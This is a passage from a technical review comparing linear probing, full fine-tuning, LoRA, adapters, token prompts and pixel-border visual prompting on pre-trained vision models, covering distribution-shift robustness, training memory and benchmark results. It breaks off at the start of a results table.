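- Some ideal feature extractor $B_\star$, with a suitable head, gives the correct answer for both ordinary and shifted inputs, and the pre-trained extractor $B_0$ is close to it.
- The shift is large, in the sense that shifted inputs include directions outside the span of the training data.
- The head starts at zero or at random values, and training takes infinitesimally small steps.
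- The directions that the features respond to are neither wholly inside nor wholly outside the span of the training data.

Under these conditions,

$$\frac{L_{\text{ood}}(\text{linear probe})}{L_{\text{ood}}(\text{fine-tuning at time } t)} \to 0 \quad \text{as } B_0 \to B_\star,$$

where $L_{\text{ood}}$ is the average squared error on shifted inputs. With good enough features, the probe's error becomes negligible beside that of fine-tuning, whatever the time $t$ at which fine-tuning stops. In-distribution the ranking reverses unless the pre-trained features are already perfect, because fine-tuning can correct their flaws and a probe cannot.

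### A worked example

Suppose each input has two coordinates and the correct answer is $x_1 + x_2$. The pre-trained feature, $b \cdot x$ with $b = (1, 1)$, is already ideal, and the model multiplies it by a head $v$. Every training input is $(1, 0)$, with the answer 1.

A linear probe keeps $b$ fixed and raises the head $v$ until $v \cdot 1 = 1$. With $v = 1$, the model also gives the correct answer, 1, on the unfamiliar input $(0, 1)$.

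Full fine-tuning starts from $v = 0$ and changes both parts to reduce the loss $(v b_1 - 1)^2$. With very small steps, they move according to

$$\frac{db_1}{dt} = -2(vb_1 - 1)\,v, \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = -2(vb_1 - 1)\,b_1.$$

The second coordinate, $b_2$, stays at 1 because every training input has a zero there. Multiplying the first equation by $b_1$ and the second by $v$ makes their right-hand sides equal, so $b_1^2 - v^2$ never changes. It starts at 1, so it is still 1 at the end of training, when $v b_1 = 1$. Substituting $b_1 = 1/v$ gives $v^4 + v^2 - 1 = 0$, so $v \approx 0.786$ and $b_1 \approx 1.272$.

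The fine-tuned model is right on $(1, 0)$, since $0.786 \times 1.272 = 1$. But on $(0, 1)$ it predicts $v b_2 = 0.786$ instead of 1. Because the feature grew along the first coordinate, the head $v$ stopped growing before it reached the value of 1 that the second coordinate needs. Stopping training sooner would make this error larger, because the prediction on $(0, 1)$ equals $v$, which rises from 0 to 0.786 during training.

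### Signs of distortion in deep networks

When Kumar and colleagues used the shifted test images to choose the learning rate and stopping point, fine-tuning's average accuracy rose from 59.3% to 61.3%, still below the 67.1% of a linear probe tuned the same way. Ordinary overfitting late in training is therefore not the main cause of the gap. FMoW was an exception. With settings chosen this way, fine-tuning scored 40.2% there and the probe 37.1%.

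They also measured how far each image's feature vector moved during fine-tuning. On Living-17, the average distance was 0.0188 for in-distribution images and 0.0167 for shifted ones. This order matches the theory, but the difference is too small to be strong evidence for it. In the linear model, features in uncovered directions do not move at all, whereas here the features of shifted images moved almost 90% as far as those of in-distribution images. Some movement is expected, because real photographs of brown bears and black bears have much in common.

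A third test examined the effect of feature quality. With an older version of MoCo that was 10% less accurate on ImageNet, fine-tuning beat the probe on the shifted Living-17 images, 71% to 66%. The worked example suggests one way this can happen. If the pre-trained feature is $b = (1, 1.3)$, the probe predicts 1.3 on $(0, 1)$, while fine-tuning predicts about 1.02 because the errors in the feature and the head happen to cancel. The theorem requires good features partly because errors can cancel in this way.

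### Probing first, then fine-tuning

If the error comes from a head that starts far from its best value, one remedy is to train the head first. Kumar and colleagues fit a linear probe, use it as the starting head, and then fine-tune all the weights. This removes the error completely in the worked example. With $v = 1$ and $b_1 = 1$, the training loss is already zero, so fine-tuning leaves the weights unchanged and the prediction on $(0, 1)$ remains 1.

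The proof by Kumar and colleagues covers only this easy case, in which the features are already perfect and fine-tuning has nothing to improve. In their experiments, probing and then fine-tuning averaged 85.7% accuracy in-distribution and 68.9% on shifted images, better than either method alone in both cases. The features of in-distribution Living-17 images moved only 0.0011, about a seventeenth as far as in plain fine-tuning. The method also adds little computation. For ImageNet, each stage made half the usual number of passes through the data, so the total computation was the same.

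Other ways of protecting the features also helped, but less than probing first. On the shifted Living-17 images, plain fine-tuning scored 77.7% in this comparison and probing first scored 82.6%. Penalising changes to the extractor's weights gave 80.0%, and a learning rate ten times higher for the head gave 80.4%. In the worked example, making the head learn ten times as fast as the feature also helps only partly. The prediction on $(0, 1)$ ends at 0.957, which is closer than 0.786 to the correct value of 1.

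Training a linear probe before fine-tuning the whole model may not be enough when labelled images are scarce. *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) found this method generally ineffective for large pre-trained vision transformers with little training data, because the fine-tuning step still often reduced accuracy.

### Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights

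A second remedy leaves fine-tuning as it is and repairs the model afterwards. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, average each weight of the original model, $\theta_0$, with the corresponding weight of the fine-tuned model, $\theta_1$:

$$\theta = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1.$$

They call the method WiSE-FT and recommend $\alpha = 0.5$ when nothing is known about the shift. It produces a single set of weights, so the resulting model takes no longer to run than the original. They tested it with a large CLIP model, ViT-L/14, on ImageNet and five shifted sets: the four in the table above and ObjectNet, which shows household objects in varied scenes.

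| CLIP ViT-L/14 | ImageNet | Average of five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| New linear head only | 85.2% | 72.6% |
| Full fine-tuning | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Average of zero-shot and fully fine-tuned weights | 86.8% | 76.9% |

The averaged model was more accurate than either of the two models it combined, both on ImageNet and on the shifted sets. On ImageNet-A, fine-tuning had lowered accuracy from 77.7% to 65.4%, and averaging raised it to 79.9%. On six further shifts, including satellite images and video frames, averaging improved accuracy by 1.7 to 23.2 points over plain fine-tuning and lowered in-distribution accuracy by at most 0.3 points.

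When only the head is fine-tuned, it is fairly clear why averaging the original and fine-tuned weights helps. Averaging two linear heads is the same as averaging their class scores. The zero-shot head usually has the wider margin between its top two classes on shifted images, and the fine-tuned head has it on ImageNet, so the averaged scores tend to follow the head that is better on the given image. This argument does not extend to a whole network, whose output is not linear in its weights. Averaging two networks trained separately from random weights gives accuracy no better than chance. Averaging the original and fine-tuned networks presumably works because fine-tuning started from the original weights and stayed close enough to them, but Wortsman and colleagues leave the full explanation open. The method also needs an original model that can already do the task, as CLIP can. *Weight Ensembling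 Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applies the same average to language models that solve mathematics problems.

A badly initialised head cannot be the only cause of the loss. Wortsman and colleagues started fine-tuning from CLIP's own zero-shot head, which was already good, and their model still lost 4.8 points on the shifted sets. The model with only a new linear head lost 0.8 points, which feature distortion cannot explain because the features did not change.

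The claim that fine-tuning harms robustness therefore applies to plain fine-tuning, in which an engineer trains all the weights on the new task and uses the resulting model unchanged. Both remedies also train all the weights. A lightweight method that beats plain fine-tuning on shifted images does not necessarily beat either remedy.

Even with plain fine-tuning, accuracy under distribution shift depends a good deal on the settings. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 at two learning rates, one ten times the other. Accuracy differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points under shift, so an engineer who chose the learning rate by ImageNet accuracy alone would hardly notice the loss under shift.

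This may account for part of the gap that Kumar and colleagues measured. In *TRACER*, Asadollahzadeh, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the same CLIP model on ImageNet at a learning rate at most a tenth of the lowest that Kumar and colleagues tried for plain fine-tuning. The *TRACER* model averaged 57.1% on ImageNetV2, R, Sketch and A, where Kumar and colleagues' results average 48.1% for fine-tuning and 58.1% for the probe. The two fine-tuning recipes may also differ in other ways.

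### Later support and disagreement

Asadollahzadeh and colleagues also offer a version of the theory that does not depend on a bad head. They keep CLIP's text encoder fixed, so that the targets for the image features never move, and they treat the image encoder as a matrix $W$. Gradient descent from the pre-trained matrix $W_0$ then ends at

$$W = W_0(I - P) + W_{\text{task}},$$

where $P$ projects onto the directions that the training images span and $W_{\text{task}}$ is the smallest matrix that best fits the new task. Fine-tuning keeps the old features outside those directions and overwrites them inside. This fits Wortsman and colleagues' finding that CLIP loses robustness even when it starts from a good head. In a real CLIP encoder, the overwriting appeared mainly in the deeper half, where the fine-tuned layers drifted away from the pre-trained ones.

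Asadollahzadeh and colleagues propose TRACER, which keeps a running average of the model's weights throughout training, including the original ones, and penalises the model when its outputs differ from those of the averaged model. On the same four shifted datasets, TRACER scored 65.5%, compared with 59.5% for zero-shot CLIP. Model Stock, which averages original and fine-tuned weights, scored 62.4%. The paper gives two sets of figures for probing and then fine-tuning, 59.4% in one and 61.3% in the other, so that method did little more than recover what plain fine-tuning had lost. Each pass through the data took about 38% longer with TRACER than with plain fine-tuning.

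There is also support from other settings. *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) studies models that many users train together without pooling their data and then adapt individually. On DomainNet, models whose features changed more also lost more general accuracy, and training a linear probe before fine-tuning reduced the change. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) found that probing first also reduced feature changes in language models. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a benchmark, ImageNet-RIB, on which models with more diverse pre-training lost more when fine-tuned. Kumar and colleagues had expected the gap between full fine-tuning and linear probing to grow as pre-trained features improved.

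The clearest contrary result is in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* by Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), who trained a vision transformer on one DomainNet style at a time and tested it on the others. Full fine-tuning had the highest average accuracy of seven methods (73%), and the linear probe had the lowest (61%). These are the best values reached at any point in training, but that alone is unlikely to reverse a 24-point lead for the linear probe.

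Pre-training probably matters more. Kumar and colleagues used CLIP on DomainNet because they thought features from ImageNet alone would be too poor for a linear probe to outperform full fine-tuning. The newer experiment used a transformer pre-trained only on ImageNet-21k, a larger labelled collection from the same project. The disagreement is therefore consistent with the theory. The theory's weakness is that nobody can measure a deep network's distance from an ideal feature extractor, so its condition that the features be good is easier to invoke after an experiment than to check before one.

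A probe's success also depends on which layer's features it uses. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) found that when the new task differs from the pre-training data, the final layers of vision transformers, where engineers usually attach a probe, deteriorate more than the intermediate layers. A standard probe may therefore perform poorly because of the choice of layer as much as because the model is frozen.

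*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that simple linear networks with one output, the kind that Kumar and colleagues analyse, miss some of the ways pre-training can affect fine-tuning. In the slightly richer networks it studies, the relative scale of the initial weights is crucial. Even in the worked example, the harm from distortion depends on the scale of the pre-trained feature as well as the information it contains. A feature of $b = (3, 3)$ contains the same information as $(1, 1)$, but fine-tuning from it gives 0.994 on $(0, 1)$, which is almost correct, while fine-tuning from $(0.5, 0.5)$ gives 0.470.

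### Fine-tuning and deliberate attacks

Li and colleagues also attacked their models during training, using PGD to change each pixel value by at most 1/255. On Caltech-256, a set of everyday object photographs, robust accuracy rose to about 25% after some 400 training steps and then fell to about 10%, while ordinary accuracy climbed to around 90%. This happened with full fine-tuning and with several lightweight methods. PGD took only 15 steps, so a stronger attack might have lowered robust accuracy further.

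Accuracy on shifted images instead rose with ordinary accuracy and then levelled off. If an engineer stops training at that point, the model may therefore have already lost much of the little resistance to attack it had gained.

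## Adapters, LoRA and token prompts against full fine-tuning

Adapters, LoRA and token prompts change more of a model than a linear probe does, but less than full fine-tuning. Engineers freeze the original weights and train a few added parameters inside the network, together with a new head, on labelled images. The main appeal of these methods is that they use fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning, which doesn't establish whether they also protect accuracy under distribution shift.

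### How each method changes the network

In ViT-B, the base-sized vision transformer, each token is a vector of $d = 768$ numbers and passes through 12 layers. Each layer has an attention block, which mixes information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately.

An adapter is a narrow two-layer network that sits after one of these blocks. It shrinks the vector $x$ to $r$ numbers with a matrix $D$, applies a non-linear function $\sigma$, expands the result to $d$ numbers with a matrix $U$, and adds it to the original vector:

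$$h = x + U\,\sigma(Dx).$$

If $U$ starts near zero, the network initially behaves almost exactly as it did before.

LoRA changes the weight matrices themselves. For a frozen matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $d$ columns, it learns a matrix $B$ with $r$ columns and a matrix $A$ with $r$ rows, and uses

$$W = W_0 + BA.$$

With $d = 768$ and $r = 8$, $B$ and $A$ together contain 12,288 numbers, compared with 589,824 in $W_0$. Applying LoRA to all four attention matrices in each of the 12 layers therefore takes 589,824 trainable numbers, as many as in one full matrix and about 0.7% of the model.

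The product $BA$ responds to at most $r$ directions in its input, and the layer's output is unchanged for any $x$ with $Ax = 0$. The change can be large along the other directions, so a low rank does not guarantee that the model stays close to the original. After training, an engineer can add $BA$ to $W_0$ and use the sum as an ordinary weight matrix.

Token prompts leave the weight matrices alone and lengthen the sequence of tokens. In the shallow version, as Xiao and colleagues write it, the first layer receives

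$$[x_{\text{cls}};\, P;\, x_1;\, \dots;\, x_N],$$

where $x_1$ to $x_N$ are the patches, $x_{\text{cls}}$ is a summary token that the head reads at the end, and $P$ holds the learned vectors. The deep version supplies a fresh set of prompts at every layer. Fifty prompts at the first layer of ViT-B take 38,400 parameters (0.04% of the model), and fifty at every layer take 460,800 (0.5%).

The attention formula shows what a prompt can do. Suppose that, in one attention head of the first layer, a patch originally receives the output $o$, a weighted average over the image tokens. If a share $\lambda$ of its attention now goes to the prompts, the output becomes

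$$o' = (1-\lambda)\,o + \lambda\,p,$$

where $p$ is a weighted average of the vectors that the prompts contribute. The prompts dilute what the patch receives from the image and add something learned, but in that layer they cannot change how the patch divides its remaining attention among the image tokens. Later layers process the altered tokens, so the effect can grow with depth.

### The four parts of training memory

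Xiao and colleagues divide the memory used in training into weights, gradients, optimiser state and activations. The optimiser state is the data the training algorithm keeps between steps. Adam, the usual choice for transformers, keeps two running averages for each trained parameter. Activations are the intermediate results of the forward pass, which the computer stores to calculate gradients.

ViT-B has about 86 million parameters. At 32 bits, or 4 bytes, per number, the first three parts come to:

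| | Full fine-tuning | Training an added 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 344 MB | 346 MB |
| Gradients | 344 MB | 1.7 MB |
| Adam's two averages | 688 MB | 3.4 MB |
| Total before activations | 1,376 MB | 351 MB |

Training only the added parameters removes nearly all the gradient and optimiser memory, which is about three-quarters of this total. It saves much less activation memory, because the gradient for a first-layer prompt still has to pass back through all 12 frozen layers.

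Freezing weights makes some stored activations unnecessary. For a linear step $y = Wx$, let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $y$. Computing the weight gradient, $g x^\top$, requires the stored input $x$, but computing the gradient to pass further back, $W^\top g$, does not. If $W$ is frozen, the computer can discard $x$ unless another step needs it. Non-linear steps, such as the softmax in attention, still need their stored values.

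*Visual Prompting Reimagined* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the result on ViT-L/16, a larger transformer with 304 million parameters, using batches of 128 images.

| Method | Parameters trained | Training memory | Time per pass through the data | Images per second in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 304.33 million | 41.5 GB | 520 s | 79.6 |
| LoRA | 1.00 million | 33.1 GB | 363 s | 79.4 |
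| Token prompts | 0.25 million | 33.7 GB | 334 s | 76.4 |
| Adapters | 2.17 million | 32.4 GB | 357 s | 63.4 |
| Linear probe | 0.01 million | 9.7 GB | 121 s | 79.6 |

LoRA trains about 0.3% of the parameters but needs 80% as much memory as full fine-tuning. If the experiment used 32-bit numbers, the weights, gradients and optimiser state took up only 4.9 GB of the 41.5 GB used by full fine-tuning, and activations took up most of the rest. A linear probe uses far less memory because the gradient stops at the head.

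Activation memory grows with the batch size, unlike the memory for gradients and optimiser state. With 16 images per batch instead of 128, gradients and optimiser state would make up roughly two-fifths of the memory for full fine-tuning, so removing them would save a much larger share.

The position of the trained parameters can affect memory use more than their number. On a ResNet-101, Zhang and colleagues found that learning a change to the input pixels used 12.2 GB of memory, more than the 10.3 GB for full fine-tuning. Learning a change to the activations near the end of the network used only 6.3 GB with the same number of trained parameters, because the gradient was backpropagated through far fewer layers.

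### Storage and speed in use

Fully fine-tuning ViT-B for twenty tasks takes 6.9 GB of storage. One frozen copy and twenty sets of added parameters, each 0.5% of the model's size, take about 380 MB, not counting the heads.

The speed of the adapted model depends on what the method adds. LoRA doesn't slow the model once its update is merged into the weight matrix. Token prompts make the sequence longer. Fifty prompts bring a ViT-B/16 from 197 tokens to 247, so every attention head compares about 57% more pairs of tokens. Zhang and colleagues' prompts slowed the model by only 4%, but judging by their parameter count, they used about ten prompts per layer.

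Adapters add extra steps that the processor must carry out in sequence. In the same experiment, ordinary adapters reduced speed by 20%. A variant called AdaptFormer reduced it by 70%, despite having fewer parameters than either LoRA or the ordinary adapters. The particular software may explain part of that slowdown, but the result suggests that parameter counts don't reliably predict running time.

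### Robustness on combined image and text tasks

In *Benchmarking Robustness of Adaptation Methods on Pre-trained Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2023) compared 11 adaptation methods on four datasets. Models answer questions about an image in VQAv2 and GQA, judge whether a sentence is true of a pair of images in NLVR², and write a caption for an image in MSCOCO. The study's main model, CLIP-BART, passes features from a CLIP image encoder to a language model, which writes the answer.

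For images, they used 19 corruptions at five severities each and a blank white image, 96 conditions in all. For text, they made 87 kinds of change, such as typing errors, dropped words and back-translation. They measured relative robustness,

$$RR = 1 - \frac{P_I - P_O}{P_I} = \frac{P_O}{P_I},$$

where $P_I$ is the score on clean data and $P_O$ the score on corrupted data. A value of 85% means that the model keeps 85% of its clean score. The table gives the clean score first and then the relative robustness to image corruptions at the highest severity. Each lightweight method here uses one set of added parameters for all its tasks.

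| Method (share of parameters trained) | VQAv2 | GQA | NLVR² | MSCOCO captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning (100%) | 66.8, 84.9% | 55.0, 89.2% | 73.0, 90.3% | 115.0, 68.4% |
| Adapter (4.2%) | 65.4, 85.8% | 54.1, 82.5% | 73.9, 90.0% | 115.0, 68.7% |
| LoRA (5.9%) | 65.3, 84.8% | 53.2, 82.6% | 73.6, 90.1% | 114.5, 69.3% |
| Token prompt (2.0%) | 44.0, omitted | 37.5, omitted | 52.0, omitted | 103.7, 68.6% |

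Chen and colleagues left out the robustness of prompts on the first three tasks because the clean scores were so low. A model that performs at chance on clean data loses no accuracy when the data is corrupted, so its relative robustness would be high but meaningless.

They concluded that full fine-tuning was not consistently the most robust method and that adapters could be more robust with similar scores on clean inputs. The evidence for this is weak for image corruptions. On three of the four tasks, full fine-tuning, the adapter and LoRA are within about a point of one another. On GQA, full fine-tuning is well ahead of the adapter and LoRA when each is shared across tasks, although training a separate LoRA for each task raised LoRA's relative robustness on GQA from 82.6% to 91.2%.

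The ratio also favours methods with lower clean scores. Multiplying it by the clean score gives the average score on corrupted data. On VQAv2 this average is 56.6 for full fine-tuning and 56.0 for the adapter, so full fine-tuning still answered more questions correctly despite its lower relative robustness. On GQA the average is 49.1 for full fine-tuning and 47.4 for the separate LoRAs. The adapter's advantage is clearer for corrupted text, where it scores 50.7 on VQAv2, compared with 49.2 for full fine-tuning.

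Three of the tasks are weak tests of vision. The adapted models kept more than half their scores on every task except captioning when given a blank image, because they could guess many answers from the question alone. The methods also act mainly on the language model. The captioning scores are therefore the most relevant to image robustness, and the three leading methods hardly differ on captioning.

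Chen and colleagues also varied the amount of training data from 20% to 100% of each dataset. With more data, clean scores rose, but relative robustness, the share of its clean score that a model keeps on corrupted images, tended to fall. Longer prompts and larger adapters did not reliably increase relative robustness either, and sometimes reduced it. A model can lose relative robustness and still do better on corrupted images. For example, if its clean score rose from 60 to 66 while its relative robustness fell from 87% to 85%, its corrupted score would rise from 52.2 to 56.1.

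### Fourteen methods on one vision transformer

*Lessons and Insights from a Unifying Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Mai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides a more direct test for image classification. The researchers compared 14 lightweight methods on a ViT-B/16 pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, tuning the settings for each. Their first benchmark, VTAB-1K, has 19 tasks with 1,000 training images each. The images include ordinary photographs, medical and satellite images, and artificial scenes in which the model has to count objects or estimate distances.

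| Method | Parameters trained, without the head | Average accuracy on VTAB-1K |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0 | 61.9% |
| Full fine-tuning | 85.8 million | 70.0% |
| Token prompts, first layer | 0.07 million (0.08%) | 67.3% |
| Token prompts, every layer | 0.43 million (0.5%) | 75.6% |
| Bias terms only (BitFit) | 0.10 million (0.1%) | 75.6% |
| LoRA | 0.55 million (0.6%) | 76.5% |
| Adapters after both blocks | 0.77 million (0.9%) | 77.2% |

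Except for prompts at the first layer, the lightweight methods beat full fine-tuning and came within a few points of one another. BitFit, which trains only the constants that the network adds after its matrix multiplications, had looked inferior in earlier work, but Mai and colleagues attribute this to poor tuning. They found that the rate at which training randomly skips whole transformer blocks was especially important. Skipping blocks discourages the model from memorising a small training set, and leaving the rate at zero reduced accuracy substantially.

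Methods with similar average accuracy made different mistakes. Most pairs of methods disagreed on about 20% of images in a texture task and a retinal-disease task, and on about 35% in a task set in a simulated maze. A majority vote across methods improved accuracy on most datasets.

Mai and colleagues attribute the results to two effects. Full fine-tuning beats a linear probe on some tasks, which suggests that the features need changing. The probe wins on others, which suggests that full fine-tuning overfits or discards useful features. Lightweight methods did well in both groups, so they can evidently correct the features without overfitting or losing useful ones when trained on 1,000 images.

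### Accuracy under distribution shift

To test robustness to distribution shift, Mai and colleagues trained CLIP ViT-B/16 on 100 images from each ImageNet class, starting from CLIP's zero-shot head. They averaged its accuracy on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A.

| Method | ImageNet | Average of four shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 75.0% | 42.5% |
| BitFit | 75.3% | 55.4% |
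| LoRA | 76.6% | 55.9% |
| Adapters after both blocks | 75.0% | 56.9% |

The eight lightweight methods in this test scored 12 to 14 points higher than full fine-tuning on the shifted sets and had about the same accuracy on ImageNet. Token prompts were not among them, so the result does not directly cover prompts.

Earlier results make the advantage less impressive. Asadollahzadeh and colleagues measured 59.5% for the same CLIP model on the same four sets without any training, so even the best lightweight method appears to have lost some robustness. After plain fine-tuning on all of ImageNet at a low learning rate, their model scored 57.1%, slightly more than any of the lightweight methods here. Much of the 12-to-14-point gap may therefore come from a harmful recipe for full fine-tuning.

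Averaging the original and trained weights changed the ranking. For LoRA this only requires scaling the update, since

$$(1-\alpha)W_0 + \alpha(W_0 + BA) = W_0 + \alpha BA.$$

It helped the lightweight methods, but it helped full fine-tuning more, so that full fine-tuning came out ahead on both ImageNet and the shifted sets. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) confirms Wortsman and colleagues' finding for the larger CLIP ViT-L/14, with a gain from 65.2% to 75.8% on the same four sets.

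The learning rate complicates any such comparison. In *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP*, Xia (2026) tried to control for it by training CLIP ViT-B/32 with full fine-tuning or LoRA at the same four learning rates, with five random seeds each. The models were trained on either satellite images or photographs of pet breeds. Xia then tested them, without further training, on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. The original model scored 60.2%. After training on pets, the LoRA models averaged 58.0% and the fully fine-tuned models averaged 8.5%.

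These averages exaggerate LoRA's advantage, because at the lowest learning rate LoRA barely learned the pet breeds, scoring only 19.1%. The same learning rate changes the model by different amounts in the two methods, so it is fairer to compare models that learned the task equally well. At its best setting, LoRA scored 91.9% on pets and kept 51.9% on CIFAR-100. Full fine-tuning scored at most 91.2% on pets, and its CIFAR-100 accuracy was about 5%.

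This is good evidence that LoRA preserves more of CLIP's other abilities, but CIFAR-100 is a different task rather than a shifted version of the pet photographs. Full fine-tuning with a separate head can also misalign the image and text vectors without destroying the information in the features, which may explain some of the collapse.

A less broadly trained model does not need the same protection during full fine-tuning. In *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) trained a model on one of eight ImageNet variants at a time and measured the average change in accuracy on the other seven, a benchmark they call ImageNet-RIB. For a ViT-B/16 pre-trained on ImageNet alone, full fine-tuning improved accuracy by 1.3 points, LoRA by 0.9 and a linear probe by 0.7. The results for full fine-tuning ranged from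 a loss of 4.0 points after training on ImageNet-A to a gain of 5.9 after training on ImageNet-C. LoRA limited both the harm and the benefit, with results ranging from a loss of 0.1 to a gain of 2.6.

Hwang and colleagues found the opposite ranking for a CLIP model pre-trained on two billion web images. Full fine-tuning severely reduced robustness and the linear probe did best, as Kumar and colleagues' theory would suggest.

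Li and colleagues also tested their models against deliberate attacks, which the results above do not cover. BitFit gave the best trade-off between ordinary and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and Compacter, a compressed form of adapter, gave the best on Caltech-256. The methods ranked differently under distribution shift.

### Tasks where full fine-tuning still does better

Overfitting limits full fine-tuning on VTAB-1K, but the risk is lower with ample training data. Zhang and colleagues trained ViT-L/16 on the complete training sets of 19 tasks in three groups, and full fine-tuning had the highest average in every group.

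| Method | Fine-grained recognition | VTAB tasks | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 91.4% | 92.0% | 93.9% |
| LoRA | 86.9% | 89.8% | 91.5% |
| Token prompts | 86.3% | 89.2% | 90.1% |
| Best lightweight method in the group | 89.9% | 90.7% | 92.2% |

The difference is largest in fine-grained recognition, such as distinguishing bird species or car models. On car models, full fine-tuning scored 89.4%, training only the normalisation layers scored 75.6%, and a linear probe scored 65.2%. Training on ImageNet does little to teach a model the details that distinguish one car from another.

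Mai and colleagues found that, with large training sets, lightweight methods matched full fine-tuning on satellite scenes and on estimating distances in artificial images once they trained 2% to 5% of the parameters. The lightweight methods beat full fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, which resembles the pre-training data. Zhang and colleagues' LoRA trained only 0.3% of a model pre-trained on a smaller collection, so their findings are compatible with Mai's. A task that differs greatly from the pre-training data seems to need more trainable parameters, though not necessarily all of them. Training 5% of ViT-B means training about 4 million parameters and storing 17 MB per task, ten times as much as for a typical token prompt.

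Full fine-tuning also performed best under distribution shift in Li and colleagues' DomainNet experiment, which used narrower pre-training than CLIP's. The five lightweight methods performed similarly to one another and much better than the linear probe.

The two studies reached opposite results with little training data. Both trained only the normalisation layers on VTAB-1K. Mai and colleagues found that this beat full fine-tuning by 4.7 points, while Zhang and colleagues found that it averaged about 10 points lower. The studies used different models, pre-training data and training settings, and neither isolates the cause of the disagreement. An engineer with 1,000 labelled images would do well to compare both methods on held-out data before relying on either ranking.

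## One learned border of pixels on a frozen CLIP

Adapters, LoRA and token prompts require access to the network's internals when it runs. Visual prompting, which began as a way to attack models, changes only the pixels, so it also works with a model on someone else's server.

### Adversarial reprogramming

Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, made ImageNet classifiers do tasks their developers never intended, such as counting squares. They placed a small picture of squares, 36 pixels wide, in the middle of an image 299 pixels wide and filled the rest with a learned pattern, the same for every picture. The first ten ImageNet classes stood for the numbers one to ten, so "white shark" meant three squares and "ostrich" meant ten. Training adjusted only the pattern until the network output the right class for each number of squares.

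All six networks counted squares with at least 97.6% accuracy. With other patterns, they scored 95% to 98% on handwritten digits and 59% to 69% on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training did not help the defender, since an Inception network trained that way scored 97.5% on the digits once reprogrammed, the same as an ordinary one. Adversarial training prepares a network for small perturbations, but an attacker can make this pattern as strong as they like.

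It may seem odd that adding the same pattern to every picture can change what a network computes. In a linear model it can't, because the pattern adds the same amount to a class's score whatever the picture contains. Elsayed and colleagues point out that the trick depends on non-linear steps. Take a tiny network with fixed weights and two inputs between −1 and 1, to which the attacker adds constants $a_1$ and $a_2$:

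$$f(x) = \max(0,\, x_1 + a_1) + \max(0,\, x_2 + a_2).$$

With $a = (1, -1)$, the second term is always zero and $f(x) = x_1 + 1$. With $a = (-1, 1)$, the first term is always zero and $f(x) = x_2 + 1$. Changing the constants changes which input the network uses, even though its weights stay the same.

### The border

Bahng, Jahanian and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Visual Prompts for Adapting Large-Scale Models*, used the same technique to adapt models, including CLIP ViT-B/32. They had overlooked the work on reprogramming in their first version. After readers pointed it out, they credited it and withdrew their claim to a new method. For a frozen model with weights $\theta$, they look for the prompt $v_\phi$ that makes the correct labels most likely:

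$$\max_\phi P_{\theta;\phi}(y \mid x + v_\phi).$$

They resize every image to 224 by 224 pixels and add the prompt to the outer 30 pixels on each side. Elsayed and colleagues had put their pattern around the picture, but here it lies on top. A border of width $p$ on an image with $C$ colour channels, height $H$ and width $W$ has $2Cp(H + W - 2p)$ parameters, which gives

$$2 \cdot 3 \cdot 30 \cdot (224 + 224 - 60) = 69{,}840.$$

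The border covers 46% of the image, but CLIP ViT-B/32 cuts the image into a 7-by-7 grid of patches, each 32 pixels wide, so the border reaches only the 24 outer patches. Because the encoder's first step is linear, adding fixed pixels to a patch has the same effect as adding a fixed vector of 768 numbers to its token. For this model, the border therefore amounts to at most $24 \times 768 = 18{,}432$ independent numbers, and about three-quarters of the border's parameters are redundant. The border affects the 25 inner patches only through attention.

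Bahng and colleagues compared borders and square patches of various sizes on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images. The 30-pixel border did best, and accuracy started to fall once a prompt had more than about 70,000 parameters. Even a single learned pixel raised CLIP's zero-shot accuracy by about 3 points.

### Matching old outputs to new labels

A prompt doesn't change the model's list of outputs, so the user has to decide what each output means for the new task. CLIP makes this easy because the sentence vectors for the new class names serve as the head. Bahng and colleagues used a fixed template, usually "This is a photo of a" followed by the class name, and trained only the pixels.

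For ordinary classifiers, they followed Elsayed and colleagues in assigning each new class to an arbitrary old one and ignoring the remaining outputs. In a small test with cats and dogs, an ImageNet ResNet-50 reached 100% accuracy when "dog" was matched to a dog class such as chihuahua and "cat" to a cat class. Accuracy was 62.5% when they swapped the two, so the border evidently could not make the network classify every cat as a dog and every dog as a cat.

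The later paper *LoR-VP* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the mapping matters by combining one prompt design with several ways of reading the outputs. One method, which matches old classes to new ones using the model's prediction frequencies, scored 46.4% on CIFAR-100 with a ViT-B/16 pre-trained on about 11,000 ImageNet classes. Replacing the mapping with a trained linear head raised accuracy to 89.7%, but the head scored 88.9% without a prompt.

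### Twelve datasets without a deliberate shift

Bahng and colleagues first tested the border on 12 datasets whose training and test images come from the same source. The table shows results for seven of them and the average across all 12.

| CLIP ViT-B/32 | Zero-shot | Border | Linear probe | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
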